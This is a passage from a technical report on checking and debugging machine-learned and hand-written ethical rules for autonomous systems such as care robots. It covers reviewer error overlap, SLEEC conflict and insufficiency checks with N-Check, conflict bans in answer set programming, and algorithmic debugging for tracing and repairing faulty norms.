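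If reviewers still approve too readily, the team can show them several specifications and ask which one is valid, as Siu and colleagues propose, instead of asking whether a particular one is. An ethicist might see two versions of the speed disjunct, one with its limit on harm and one without, and have to choose between them. That makes the limit hard to overlook, but someone has to think of the alternative first.

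### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding reviewers should catch more errors. If each reviewer finds 60% of the errors, and reviewers miss errors independently of one another, two reviewers together find 84%, because both miss the same error only 40% × 40% = 16% of the time. Five would find about 99%.

Reviewers with the same training are unlikely to be so independent. Suppose nobody in the group would ever notice 30% of the errors, for example because those errors concern situations that occur only on night shifts and all the reviewers work days. Each reviewer still finds 60% of all the errors, but only from among the 70% that the group can notice.

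| Reviewers | Found if misses are independent | Found if 30% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

In the second case, the second reviewer adds nine percentage points instead of 24, and the next three add almost nothing.

The pneumonia project is a real example of overlapping mistakes, though they were made by computer models rather than people. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared several models on the same test patients, of whom about 450 had died. At the most lenient setting, where each model predicted that roughly 60% of patients would survive, five of the models each wrongly predicted survival for an average of about 75 patients who died. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of all five being wrong about even one of the same patients. All five were wrong about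 33 of them. The models had learned from the same records, and some deaths were presumably hard for any model to predict. Comparing several models was still worthwhile, because 58 of the 144 patients whom at least one model got wrong were missed by only one.

Human reviewers may also miss the same errors as one another. In the 2023 experiment, people familiar with formal methods and people unfamiliar with them gave the three answers in similar proportions, with no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that adding a logician to a panel of laypeople would not by itself remove a tendency to approve specifications, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were wrong about the same ones.

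Agreement between reviewers can also make a review look more complete than it is. Suppose the rules contain 20 errors, six of which nobody in the group can see. Two reviewers each find 12 of the other 14, with about ten in common. A standard way to estimate the total, which ecologists use to count animals, is to multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number of errors both found. This gives 12 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 14. The team would conclude that it had found nearly every error, though six would remain in the rules.

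Planted errors can expose a blind spot that the reviewers share, but only if the person who plants them doesn't have it. For the care-home robot, a night nurse or a resident's relative might be better at this than another ethicist from the reviewers' department. They would also make useful reviewers, even if they found fewer errors, because the errors they found would more likely be ones the others had missed.

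## Running automatic checks for conflicting and missing obligations

A program can search the situations that the rules' vocabulary can describe for those in which the rules contradict one another or permit something that people have said must not happen. This search can include situations that reviewers may never think of, such as one that arises only at night when all the reviewers work days. Nearly all the measured evidence on such checks comes from handwritten norms. But the checks work the same way regardless of how the rules were written, so an engineer could also run them on a machine-learned rule set after translating it into a language that the checker reads.

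### Five faults that a program can look for

The checkers with the most published results read rules in SLEEC, the controlled language for norms mentioned earlier. A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*". The trigger is an event, sometimes combined with conditions on measures, which are values the system can read at any moment, such as whether a person is dressed. The word "within" sets a deadline, "unless" introduces an exception, and "otherwise" gives a fallback in case the deadline passes. Here is a rule for a robot that helps people dress:

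```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed
```

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for finding five kinds of fault in SLEEC rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that implements it. The paper defines the faults in terms of traces. A trace is a possible history, recorded as a list of moments with the time, the events and the value of every measure at each moment. A rule set allows a trace if the trace breaks none of the rules.

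| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No allowed trace contains the rule's trigger, so the trigger can never occur without a violation | When a dressed user asks, the robot must open the curtain within 30 minutes and must not open it for 40 |
| Situational conflict | After some history that has broken no rule so far, the rule's trigger leaves no way to obey all the rules | Worked through below |
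| Redundancy | Removing the rule allows no new traces | "Open within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of signalling |
| Over-restriction | No allowed trace achieves a stated purpose | After a fall the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay for the 30 minutes people want |
| Insufficiency | Some allowed trace contains a stated concern | A resident refuses an urgent dose and nobody hears about it for an hour |

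The last example is invented, and the others come from the N-Check paper.

Checking for conflict and redundancy requires only the rules, but checking for over-restriction and insufficiency also requires people to write down what the system is for and what it must never let happen. The program relies on people to classify each behaviour as desirable or as a concern. The N-Check paper lists the same behaviour (a request from a user who is dressed) first as a privacy concern and later as desirable.

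### How each check becomes a question for a solver

A satisfiability solver takes a set of logical statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist. N-Check turns every rule into a statement about events and times. The curtain rule becomes: for every request at a time *t* when the user is not underdressed, there is an opening at some time *t′* with *t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + 30. N-Check then adds one more statement, which depends on the fault it is looking for:

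- Rule *r* is in vacuous conflict if the rules together with "the trigger of *r* occurs" have **no** solution.
- Rule *r* is redundant if the other rules together with "something breaks *r*" have **no** solution.
- The rules are over-restrictive if they have **no** solution together with the purpose.
- The rules are insufficient if they **have** a solution together with the concern.

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the checker must look for a history after which *every* continuation breaks a rule, and this does not translate directly into a search for one solution. Feng and colleagues solve this by using the fact that each SLEEC obligation covers an unbroken stretch of time. A duty to do something by a deadline is blocked if a prohibition that the robot cannot escape covers all the remaining time. N-Check therefore looks for a history that ends with a rule's trigger occurring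 while its response is blocked, which a solver can search for directly.

N-Check also uses the solver's answer to explain the result. If there is a solution, it is a trace, which N-Check prints as a timeline. If there is none, the solver returns a proof, a chain of steps from the rules to a contradiction. N-Check works backwards from the contradiction, discards any steps that did not contribute to it, and highlights the events, conditions and deadlines that remain. Suppose one rule requires B within 10 minutes of A, and another requires B within 20 minutes of A if P also holds. The proof that the second rule is redundant never uses P, so N-Check leaves P unmarked and the reader can ignore it. For a situational conflict, N-Check prints the timeline and then has the solver prove that no continuation of it obeys the rules.

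*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) recommends removing conflicts before looking at anything else. If one rule requires B after A and another forbids it, no allowed trace contains A. Any other rule that A triggers will then look redundant. The insufficiency check only searches allowed traces, so it will find no concern that involves A, even if the rules have a gap there.

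### A learned rule that conflicts with an older one

The two rules below come from the N-Check paper, but the story of how the robot acquired them is invented. In that story, the first is an old, hand-written rule, and a learning algorithm has just produced the second.

```
Old:     when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
Learned: when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
         then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
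```

The learned rule is strange because it requires the robot to leave the curtain shut when a dressed person asks to have it opened. A learner could still infer it from a few cases in which staff objected to opening a curtain because of glare, if nobody had recorded the glare.

Someone calls support at minute 1, so the robot must open the curtain by minute 41. It is still closed at minute 11, when a dressed resident asks the robot to open it. The learned rule now forbids opening it from minute 11 up to and including minute 41. Up to this point the robot has broken no rule, but whatever it does next will break one. In roughly the layout that LEGOS-SLEEC uses, the diagnosis would be:

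```
Situational conflict under situation:
  minute 1:  SupportCalled
  minute 11: OpenCurtainRequest, underDressed = false
For rule:
  when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
Because of:
  when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

A reviewer who tries only one or two examples could easily miss this conflict because it depends on timing. The prohibition lasts for 30 minutes after the request, and the deadline is 40 minutes after the call. If the curtain is still closed, the rules conflict when the request comes between 10 and 40 minutes after the call, because the prohibition then lasts at least until the deadline. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot can still open the curtain in the last five minutes before the deadline. If the request comes before the call, the prohibition always ends in time.

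Changing the deadline is not a good repair. With 60 minutes instead of 40, the rules still conflict, but when the request comes between 30 and 60 minutes after the call. A robot that opened the curtain as soon as someone called support would avoid the conflict, but the rules don't require it to act that quickly. Somebody has to decide which rule prevails, or whether to keep the learned rule.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict with this structure that LEGOS-SLEEC found in the rules for a patient-monitoring system. While the system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors, the patient's new consent profile takes effect and forbids the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring. The diagnosis identified the two conflicting rules, and the team could trace the conflict to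 the values behind them because it had recorded which values each rule served.

### N-Check on 233 hand-written norms

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on rules for nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small mixed teams. Each team met to review and agree on its rules before anyone ran the tool.

| System | Rules | Exceptions | Situational conflicts | Insufficiencies | Rules added in repair |
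|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (help at home) | 39 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ASPEN (forest protection) | 15 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| AutoCar (priority for emergency vehicles) | 19 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| BSN (health monitoring) | 29 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DressAssist (help with dressing) | 31 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CSI-Cobot (factory robots) | 20 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| DAISY (hospital triage) | 26 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
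| DPA (data-processing agreements) | 26 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD (driver attentiveness) | 28 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | **233** | **111** | **20** | **38** | **52** |

The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop. It found 20 situational conflicts in rules that their authors had reviewed and agreed on. Three were in the rules for ALMI, the only one of the nine systems already deployed.

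Each conflict involved only two or three rules, but it arose only when two or three particular measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values, so it would be hard to spot by reading the rules. We can't tell from the 20 conflicts what share reviewers miss, because the paper does not report how many the teams had caught in their meetings.

The number of exceptions was a poor guide to the number of conflicts. DressAssist had 39 exceptions and one conflict, while SafeSCAD had three exceptions and eight conflicts. Nine systems are too few to establish a pattern, but an engineer should not assume that a rule set with few exceptions is free of conflicts.

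The paper gives different totals for the number of issues. The abstract gives 62, the table of confirmed findings adds up to 68, and the table of repairs adds up to 63. This section uses 68 because the findings table separately lists the 20 conflicts, 38 insufficiencies, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restriction. The repair total is lower because that table has four fewer issues for AutoCar and one fewer for DressAssist. The stakeholders also dismissed six reported insufficiencies as spurious because someone had described the concern too broadly.

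More than half of the confirmed issues were therefore missing obligations, which affected the repairs. Of the stakeholders' 87 rule changes, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one, and 7% merged rules. Fixing a rule set thus tends to make it longer. AutoCar started with 19 rules and gained 20, so most of what a reviewer would have to read afterwards was new or changed. The stakeholders could not resolve one issue, in SafeSCAD, during the session because it was too complex.

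The stakeholders were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method, but the stakeholders were still judging a tool made by colleagues. The study also had no control group, so it does not show that the tool's diagnosis helped them understand or repair the conflicts better than a bare list of conflicting rules would have.

A related experiment suggests that the checks matter more as rule sets grow. It tested RAINCOAT, a procedure from the other 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues that combines guidance on writing rules with automatic checks. A lawyer and a doctor who followed only the guidance wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home. They could not validate that many by hand, and the tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who ran the checks as they wrote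 produced 26 rules for the same robot and finished with no known faults. The full procedure took at least twice as long as writing with guidance alone. The participants were again co-authors, and with two people in each group, individual differences may explain some of the results.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which eight stakeholders wrote 233 rules and found 40 issues. The number of rules and most of the professions match those in the N-Check study, so this is probably the same material and should not count as independent confirmation. The new information is the stakeholders' complaint that the timeline for a conflict listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered.

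The new version of the tool shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. In one case this cut the list from 21 to three. Four practitioners tried both versions on different systems, and all four resolved conflicts and insufficiencies faster with the new one. On average they took about 40% less time for conflicts and half the time for insufficiencies. Some of the speedup came from automatic code completion, which the old version lacked. The experiment did not measure the quality of the repairs.

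For insufficiencies, the new version also lists existing rules that mention the same events as the concern. This helped when there were three such rules, but when there were nine it was little better than reading the whole set.

Stakeholders in the N-Check study also asked for suggested repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that passes the rules, a description of the system and the raw output of an older checker, SLEECVAL, to a language model. The model explains the conflict in ordinary English and proposes two ways to fix it. SLEECVAL's raw output for a conflict is a string of event names and clock ticks that an ethicist could hardly be expected to read.

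Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rule sets with planted inconsistencies. With the language model, both groups resolved all four problems, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25 minutes allowed. Without it, each group resolved two of the four before time ran out. The difference is large, but the study was very small, and both groups did the session without the model second, when they may have been tired.

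A repair counted as successful if the rules no longer conflicted, which is a weak test for norms. In an example from the paper, one rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, and another forbids calling within two minutes if the emergency level is low. Deleting either rule removes the conflict, but the robot would then either call for help after every fall, however minor, or never have to call at all. Both repairs would pass this test, so an ethicist still has to choose between them, and a fluent justification from a language model could make a poor choice easier to accept.

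### Checking after learning or inside the learner

For learned norms, the team can run the check on each finished rule set, or it can build a ban on conflicts into the learner so that it never returns conflicting rules. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that fit all the rules, the ban takes one line:

```
:- obliged(A,T), forbidden(A,T).
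```

The line is a constraint because nothing appears to the left of the `:-`. It excludes any solution in which an agent is both obliged and forbidden to do action A at time T. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* also writes the norms themselves as constraints. An obligation to do *p* when *q* holds becomes `:- not p, q.`, which excludes every solution where *q* holds and *p* does not. If another norm excludes *p* under the same condition, no solution remains in which *q* holds, so the conflict shows up as a missing solution, as it does in N-Check.

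Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, built an ILP system that could accommodate a ban on conflicts. It learns and revises the rules of virtual institutions, such as a file-sharing community whose members must contribute as well as download. The designer supplies use cases, each with a series of events and the outcome that should follow. If the current rules give a different outcome, the learner proposes the smallest revision that works, counting each rule deleted, fact added, or condition added or removed as one step. In the paper's example, the rule is that birds fly, but a penguin does not, and adding the condition `not penguin(X)` fixes this in one step. The designer also chooses which rules the learner may revise and which are fixed, and an engineer could include the ban among the fixed rules.

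The ban would not always work as intended, though. When a use case specifies every event, the program has exactly one solution. If the rules conflict, the constraint removes it, and the learner has to find other rules. But a designer may leave some events open, in which case there is one solution for each way of filling them in. The constraint then removes only the histories that contain a conflict, and the learner accepts the rules if the remaining histories turn out right. The conflict is still in the rules, but the learner has stopped looking at the situations where it occurs. To avoid this, the engineer can give the conflict a name and make its absence part of the expected outcome, which must hold in every solution:

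```
conflict :- obliged(A,T), forbidden(A,T).
expected outcome: not conflict
```

Leaving events open lets the learner test many more situations, but it takes much more computation. The solver's work grows in proportion to the length of the history when every event is given, but the problem is NP-complete when events are left open, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

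The curtain rules show that deadlines also cause trouble. If `obliged(A,T)` means that the robot must act exactly at time T, the ban misses the conflict, because the old rule does not require the robot to open the curtain at any particular minute. If it means that the robot still has a duty to fulfil at time T, the ban also rejects harmless combinations, such as the request that comes five minutes after the call. To catch the conflict and still allow harmless combinations, the engineer would have to define a blocked obligation much as N-Check does.

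The more serious objection to a ban inside the learner is that it can hide a disagreement between the people who judged the cases. Suppose Eva and Finn each refuse a dose and ask the robot to keep it private. One nurse judges that the robot must notify someone about Eva. Another judges that it must not notify anyone about Finn. Gita also refuses a dose but does not ask for privacy, and the verdict is that the robot must notify. Without a ban, the learner could return two simple rules:

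```
must_notify(X)     :- refuses_dose(X).
must_not_notify(X) :- asks_privacy(X).
```

These cover all three verdicts, but they conflict for Eva and Finn. A check after learning would print the situation that causes the conflict (a refusal combined with a request for privacy), and the team would discover that its nurses disagree about it.

With the ban in place, the learner has to separate Eva from Finn somehow. If the records happen to show that Finn lives upstairs and the other two do not, it could return this:

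```
must_notify(X)     :- refuses_dose(X), not exempt(X).
must_not_notify(X) :- refuses_dose(X), exempt(X).
exempt(X)          :- asks_privacy(X), upstairs(X).
```

These rules fit all three verdicts and can never conflict, because nobody is both exempt and not exempt. A check after learning would therefore report nothing. But residents now have a right to privacy only if they live upstairs, and the nurses never find out that they disagree. If the records showed no difference between Eva and Finn, the learner would either fail, which would at least alert the engineer, or discard one of the verdicts as noise.

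The team could guard against this by running the learner twice, first without the ban and then with it. An ethicist should review any exception that appears only in the second run, because it may serve only to prevent two verdicts from occurring together. This check takes little effort, but it is a suggestion based on the example and has not been tested.

Norm learners that use either kind of check are hard to find. GenEth checks its cases for contradictions, but its driving disjuncts still clashed. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer both prohibitions, such as a ban on emptying an apple orchard, and obligations, such as cleaning a polluted river within 20 steps. An agent with both kinds of norms could face the kind of conflict that N-Check checks for.

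The closest work concerns institutions whose rules overlap. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), Li and colleagues use ILP to revise norms that conflict when several institutions govern the same agents. *Governing Governance* builds on their method to revise a lower-tier institution's rules until they comply with those of a higher tier. Both methods pass detected faults to the learner to correct. Revising the rules avoids a blanket ban, but the smallest revision that removes a conflict could still be an arbitrary exception.

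Other researchers leave the norms as they are and decide between them afterwards. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a sister who said weeks ago not to help her cook and now asks for help with the vegetables. Most people would follow the later request, and the calculus is meant to let an agent detect and resolve such conflicts quickly. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes choosing a conflict-free set of the most important and relevant norms in advance, so that the agent does not have to reason about norms while it works. Leaving out the losing norm is a crude solution, and stakeholders in the N-Check study seldom deleted rules, although they could do so at any time.

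### Faults that survive a clean result

N-Check can miss some situational conflicts because it looks only for responses that are already blocked when the trigger occurs. A robot may also be committed to doing something that will block the response later. For example, it might have to clean a room within the next half hour, and cleaning might bar it from opening the curtain. Feng and colleagues call these conflicts transitive and leave them to future work. The situational conflicts that N-Check reports are real, but it may report none when some exist.

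The results also depend heavily on the vocabulary, because a solver treats the names of events as arbitrary symbols. Suppose one rule tells a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another tells it to send the user a warning. The robot cannot do both at once, but a checker treats them as unrelated actions and reports no conflict.

RAINCOAT addresses this by asking a language model how the terms are related. A program then removes suggestions that contradict each other, and stakeholders judge the rest. For the same nine systems as in the N-Check study, the model (GPT-4) proposed 103 relations. The stakeholders accepted 53, most of them pairs of events or conditions that cannot occur together. With these added, the checker found 13 new faults, and the stakeholders agreed that all 13 were relevant. Six were vacuous conflicts, the most severe kind, and five of those were in the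 rules for hospital triage. Without these relations, N-Check had correctly found no vacuous conflicts in any of the nine systems, and a second tool had confirmed that result.

Since nearly half of the proposed relations were wrong, someone who knows the setting has to review them. This took between 4 and 30 minutes per system. A wrong relation can do as much harm as a missing one. If someone marks two compatible actions as mutually exclusive, the checker will report conflicts that do not exist, and the team may add exceptions to resolve these false conflicts.

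Translating induced rules into SLEEC raises another problem, because every SLEEC measure has a value at every moment, while a care home's records can be blank. An engineer who translates `not harmless_delay(X)` would probably treat a blank record as "false", which preserves the robot's behaviour. But the diagnosis would then show a delay that is not harmless, and a nurse reading it would not learn that the record might be blank.

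Rules can also be consistent but wrong. The eldercare disjunct that sets no limit on harm, for example, passes the pairwise test. Of the five checks, the insufficiency check comes closest to catching such errors, but it finds only gaps that somebody has named. An empty rule set passes the other four checks, and it passes this one too if nobody has written down a concern. The insufficiency check could have exposed the omission in the customer-service chatbot's rules if someone had written down the concern that the bot might manipulate customers through fear or sadness, and if the vocabulary had a term for this. The solver would then have produced a manipulative answer that obeys both clauses. Even then, people have to decide whether a named concern is really a fault. In the N-Check study, stakeholders had to discuss at length whether it was bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track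 their health.

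## Finding the source of a wrong rule and choosing what to correct

When people reject a verdict, the quickest response is to edit the clause that produced it, but this leaves the real fault in place if the clause faithfully summarises a misjudged case or depends on a bad definition. The methods for tracing such faults, and the measurements, come mostly from work on ordinary computer programs. The applications to norms below are worked examples that use GenEth's learned driving principle and the invented care-home rules.

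### From a verdict back to its cases

The driving principle favours keeping the car in its lane even when a person is standing there. To trace this verdict, an engineer first looks for the clause behind it. That clause is the lane disjunct (lane ≥ 1), the only disjunct that favours keeping the lane. Of the six training cases, only the drifting-driver case supports it. The disjunct uses the background material that scores each action on lane keeping.

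An ethicist can then check each of these. The verdict on the drifting driver still seems right, and so do the scores. The likely source of the error is therefore the disjunct, which extends that verdict to situations nobody had judged. Deleting it would be a poor repair, because the principle would then favour neither action for the drifting driver.

### Asking about conclusions instead of clauses

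This trace is short because each disjunct refers directly to scores. In the nested care-home rules, definitions rest on other definitions, and any of them could be wrong:

```
must_notify(X)      :- refuses_dose(X), not excused(X).
excused(X)          :- harmless_delay(X), not overruled(X).
overruled(X)        :- repeated_refusal(X).
harmless_delay(X)   :- due(X,D), low_risk(D), hours_late(X,H), H < 4.
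repeated_refusal(X) :- refusals_today(X,N), N >= 3.
```

Ehud Shapiro proposed algorithmic debugging for such programs in 1982. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) traces its later history. The method has been close to ILP from the start. Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) had already described a system that learns logical theories by conjecture and refutation.

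The debugger arranges the computation as a tree, with each conclusion above the conclusions it rests on. It then prompts a person to judge whether particular conclusions are right, so the person never has to judge a rule. If a conclusion is wrong but everything directly beneath it is right, the fault lies in the rule that connects them. Every tree with a wrong conclusion at the top contains such a conclusion, because a path from one wrong conclusion down to the next must eventually end.

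Suppose Hana refuses a mild painkiller that is two hours late. She needs it before a nurse changes the dressing on her leg. The robot tells nobody, and the nurse complains that it should have.

```
There is no duty to notify about Hana       (wrong: the complaint)
|-- Hana refuses the dose                   (from the records)
`-- Hana is excused
    |-- The delay is harmless
    |   |-- A painkiller is due             (from the records)
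    |   |-- The painkiller is low-risk
    |   `-- The dose is 2 hours late        (from the records)
    `-- Nothing overrules the excuse
        `-- Hana has not refused repeatedly
            `-- She has refused once today  (from the records)
```

Caballero and his co-authors recommend letting users mark parts of a program as trusted, so suppose the team trusts the records. The session then takes two questions:

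1. Is it right that the delay is harmless? The nurse says no, so the debugger keeps only this conclusion and what lies beneath it.
2. Is it right that the painkiller is low-risk? The nurse says yes.

The conclusion about the delay is wrong, but everything it was derived from is right, so the definition of `harmless_delay` is false. If the nurse had answered no to the second question, the debugger would have traced the error to the entry that lists the painkiller as low-risk. The result depends on whether she takes "low-risk" to describe the drug in general or Hana's refusal of it that evening.

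The same method can find a missing clause. Ivo refuses a heart drug while a nurse is standing beside him, and the robot notifies the nurses. The nurse agrees that the delay is not harmless but says Ivo does have an excuse, because there is no point in reporting what a nurse has just seen. The debugger reports that `excused` is incomplete, since none of its clauses covers Ivo.

Negation makes the two kinds of fault easy to confuse. Hana complained about a missing duty, but the cause was a false clause that excused her. Ivo complained about an unwanted duty that arose because a clause was missing. Caballero and colleagues therefore consider it desirable for one debugger to handle both kinds of fault when a language includes negation.

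Shapiro's own example is encouraging for learned norms. In a faulty sorting program, one clause puts numbers on the larger side without checking that they are larger, and the debugger finds this clause after two questions. The lane disjunct also lacks a condition. Debugging can locate such an omission, but only after somebody has noticed a wrong verdict.

### Why dividing the tree saves questions

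In Shapiro's divide-and-query strategy, the person judges the conclusion whose branch comes closest to half of the remaining tree without exceeding it. The debugger keeps only that branch if the person says the conclusion is wrong, and discards the branch if the person says it is right. When the tree splits evenly, either answer removes about half of it, so ten questions are enough for roughly a thousand conclusions.

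*A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies* (Silva, 2011) applies several strategies to the same faulty arithmetic program, whose tree has 27 conclusions. Working up from the bottom takes 19 questions. Working down from the top takes 12, including one about the final result, which is already known to be wrong. Divide-and-query takes six.

In *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, Insa and Silva (2011) ran a larger comparison on 28 programs, treating each conclusion in turn as the faulty one and counting the questions needed to find it.

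| Strategy | Average share of conclusions asked about |
|---|---|
| Bottom up | 51% |
| Top down | 21% |
| Shapiro's divide-and-query | 15% |
| Insa and Silva's improved version | 13% |

The saving grows with the size of the tree. Shapiro's strategy required questions about 47% of the conclusions in a program with five, but only 0.28% (about 13 questions) in a program with 4,619.

The number of questions also depends on the tree's shape. According to Silva, the worst case grows with b log₂ n, where n is the number of conclusions and b is the average number of branches at each point. If a learned clause has 20 conditions that all come straight from the records, confirming that one is correct doesn't rule out any of the others, so the debugger may need 20 questions. Nested definitions suit this search better, although they are harder to read.

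Unlike simulated answers, people's answers are sometimes wrong. The best evidence from people comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Enlightened Debugging*. Their tool, Enlighten, shows a programmer the inputs and outputs of one suspicious step in a Java program and asks which values are wrong. It chooses the step by combining test results with earlier answers. The study used four real faults, and each of 24 participants did one debugging task with Enlighten and one with their preferred techniques. They found significantly more faults with Enlighten, and found them faster. In a separate simulation with 1,807 faults, more than 96% took fewer than ten rounds of questions.

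These were ordinary programs whose intended behavior was settled. A debugger for norms needs someone who can judge whether each intermediate conclusion is right, which may be impossible if the conclusion uses a predicate that the learner invented and named `p1`. Many debuggers accept "I don't know" and move on to another question, but they can't locate the fault if they get too many such answers.

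Even good questions can tire the person answering them. Divide-and-query jumps between unrelated parts of the tree, so a nurse might have to think about a drug, then a refusal count, then the drug again. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that produced a single question more than 1,400 lines long. They also report that the technique had still not moved from universities into industry.

As Silva points out, a correct conclusion also doesn't show that all the rules behind it are correct. If the rules wrongly treat a delay as harmless and wrongly count a resident's refusals as repeated, the two mistakes cancel out and the robot notifies someone as it should. The nurse then approves the conclusion, leaving both mistakes uncorrected.

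### Matching the correction to the source

When Dyoub and colleagues write that people can adjust learned ethical rules, this could mean any of six repairs:

| Source of the fault | Correction | What else it changes | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misjudged a case | Change the verdict | Every clause that the case helped to shape | Other judges, shown the case afresh, give the old verdict |
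| No case tests the situation | Add a case | Verdicts on similar situations that nobody has judged | The learner adds a condition that fits the case but misses the reason for the verdict |
| The vocabulary lacks a distinction | Add a feature | Every earlier case, since each needs a value for the feature | The feature separates two cases, but nobody can say why it matters |
| A background definition is wrong | Repair the definition | Every clause that uses the term | Verdicts that people had accepted change |
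| The rule language cannot express the exception | Widen the language | Clauses that seemed settled, because the learner has more rules to choose from | New cases still produce one narrow clause after another |
| People really disagree | Return the case to the people who judge cases | The robot's authority to act alone in such cases, until they agree | The verdict changes whenever the judge does |

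Comparing cases helps to find the source of a wrong rule. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. The team should give the judges a full account of each case. If a judge withdraws one verdict, that verdict was a mistake. If the judges name a fact that separates the cases, the vocabulary needs a new feature, as when GenEth's ethicist added interaction with the patient. If they stand by both verdicts and can't name such a fact, they disagree, and the engineer should not use an irrelevant difference in the records to resolve the disagreement.

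If the descriptions differ, the learner could have separated the cases, but its training examples may not have required it to. Adding a new case often fixes this, unless the rule language cannot express the distinction. For example, policy-mining algorithms that could not use "not" produced either far more rules or far less accurate ones.

**A misjudged verdict**, meaning a training example with the wrong label, shows up differently depending on the learner. Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, explains that the ILP system Popper accepts only programs that fit every example, so a mislabelled example makes it overfit or return nothing. His modified version, Noisy Popper, tolerates some errors and weighs accuracy against length, but runs more slowly. The engineer should therefore look for a strange clause that serves a single case if the learner is strict, and check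 the cases that the finished rules get wrong if it tolerates errors. Either kind of case could also be a genuine exception, so somebody has to judge it again.

Changing a single verdict can affect several clauses. Suppose the ethicist decides that the car should, after all, take over from the driver who is speeding to hospital. The speed disjunct must then lose its limit on harm to cover the new verdict. The harm disjunct must also change, because it would still favour leaving that driver in charge. The only way to prevent this while still covering the pedestrian case is to add a limit on speed. The car would then give less weight to preventing harm in situations that have nothing to do with hospitals.

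The situation with the person in the lane is untested, so the right correction is to add a seventh case. What the learner can take from it depends on how it is scored, and a new case teaches most when it differs from an old one only in the respect that matters. If keeping the lane is worse on both collision and harm, the learner could exclude the wrong verdict by adding "collision ≥ −1" to the lane disjunct, without limiting harm. If both actions score 0 on collision, as in the published pedestrian case, the learner can exclude the wrong verdict only by limiting harm.

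If the learner adds "harm ≥ −1", the principle's result changes for 1,350 of the 18,225 combinations of differentials. In all 1,350, the lane disjunct had favoured the more harmful action while the harm disjunct favoured the safer one, so the correction replaces a conflict with a definite result. An engineer can run this comparison before anyone accepts a correction, and show the ethicist a few of the changed situations.

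**A wrong definition.** Debugging showed that `harmless_delay` was false for Hana, but not how to repair it. Three changes would each produce the verdict the nurse wants:

- shorten the limit from four hours to two
- remove the painkiller from the low-risk list
- make an exception for doses that a resident needs before a treatment

*Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs* (2014) describes how a debugger for answer set programs can choose between rival diagnoses by asking yes/no questions. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (2019) applies a similar idea to ontologies, which are formal definitions of the terms in a field. There, a question counts as a proper query only if each possible answer from a fully informed expert rules out at least one diagnosis.

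For example, the team could ask the nurse whether a two-hour delay would be harmless if Hana refused the same painkiller on a day with no dressing change. If the nurse says yes, the shorter limit and the change to the low-risk list are both wrong, and only the exception remains. If she says no, the exception is not enough, and a question about a vitamin tablet that is three hours late can distinguish between the other two corrections. The debugger for answer set programs adds such answers to its test cases, and a team could likewise add them to its judged cases.

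If the nurse chooses the exception, the definition becomes:

```
harmless_delay(X) :- due(X,D), low_risk(D), not before_treatment(X),
                     hours_late(X,H), H < 4.
```

This repair also adds a feature, so someone has to record which doses precede a treatment. Otherwise, the robot will say nothing about the next resident, just as it said nothing about Hana. The new definition affects every other rule that uses the term. If another rule lets the robot wait an hour and offer a harmlessly delayed dose again, the robot will no longer do that before a dressing change, which staff may or may not want.

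An engineer could use the same kind of question to test repairs that a language model proposes. In their experiment with hand-written norms, Kleijwegt and colleagues checked only that a repair removed the conflict. The engineer could instead ask the model for several repairs, find a situation where the repairs lead to different verdicts, and ask an ethicist about it. The ethicist would then judge the case rather than the model's argument for its own suggestion. The experiment did not test this approach.

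### Doctors who edit a model by hand

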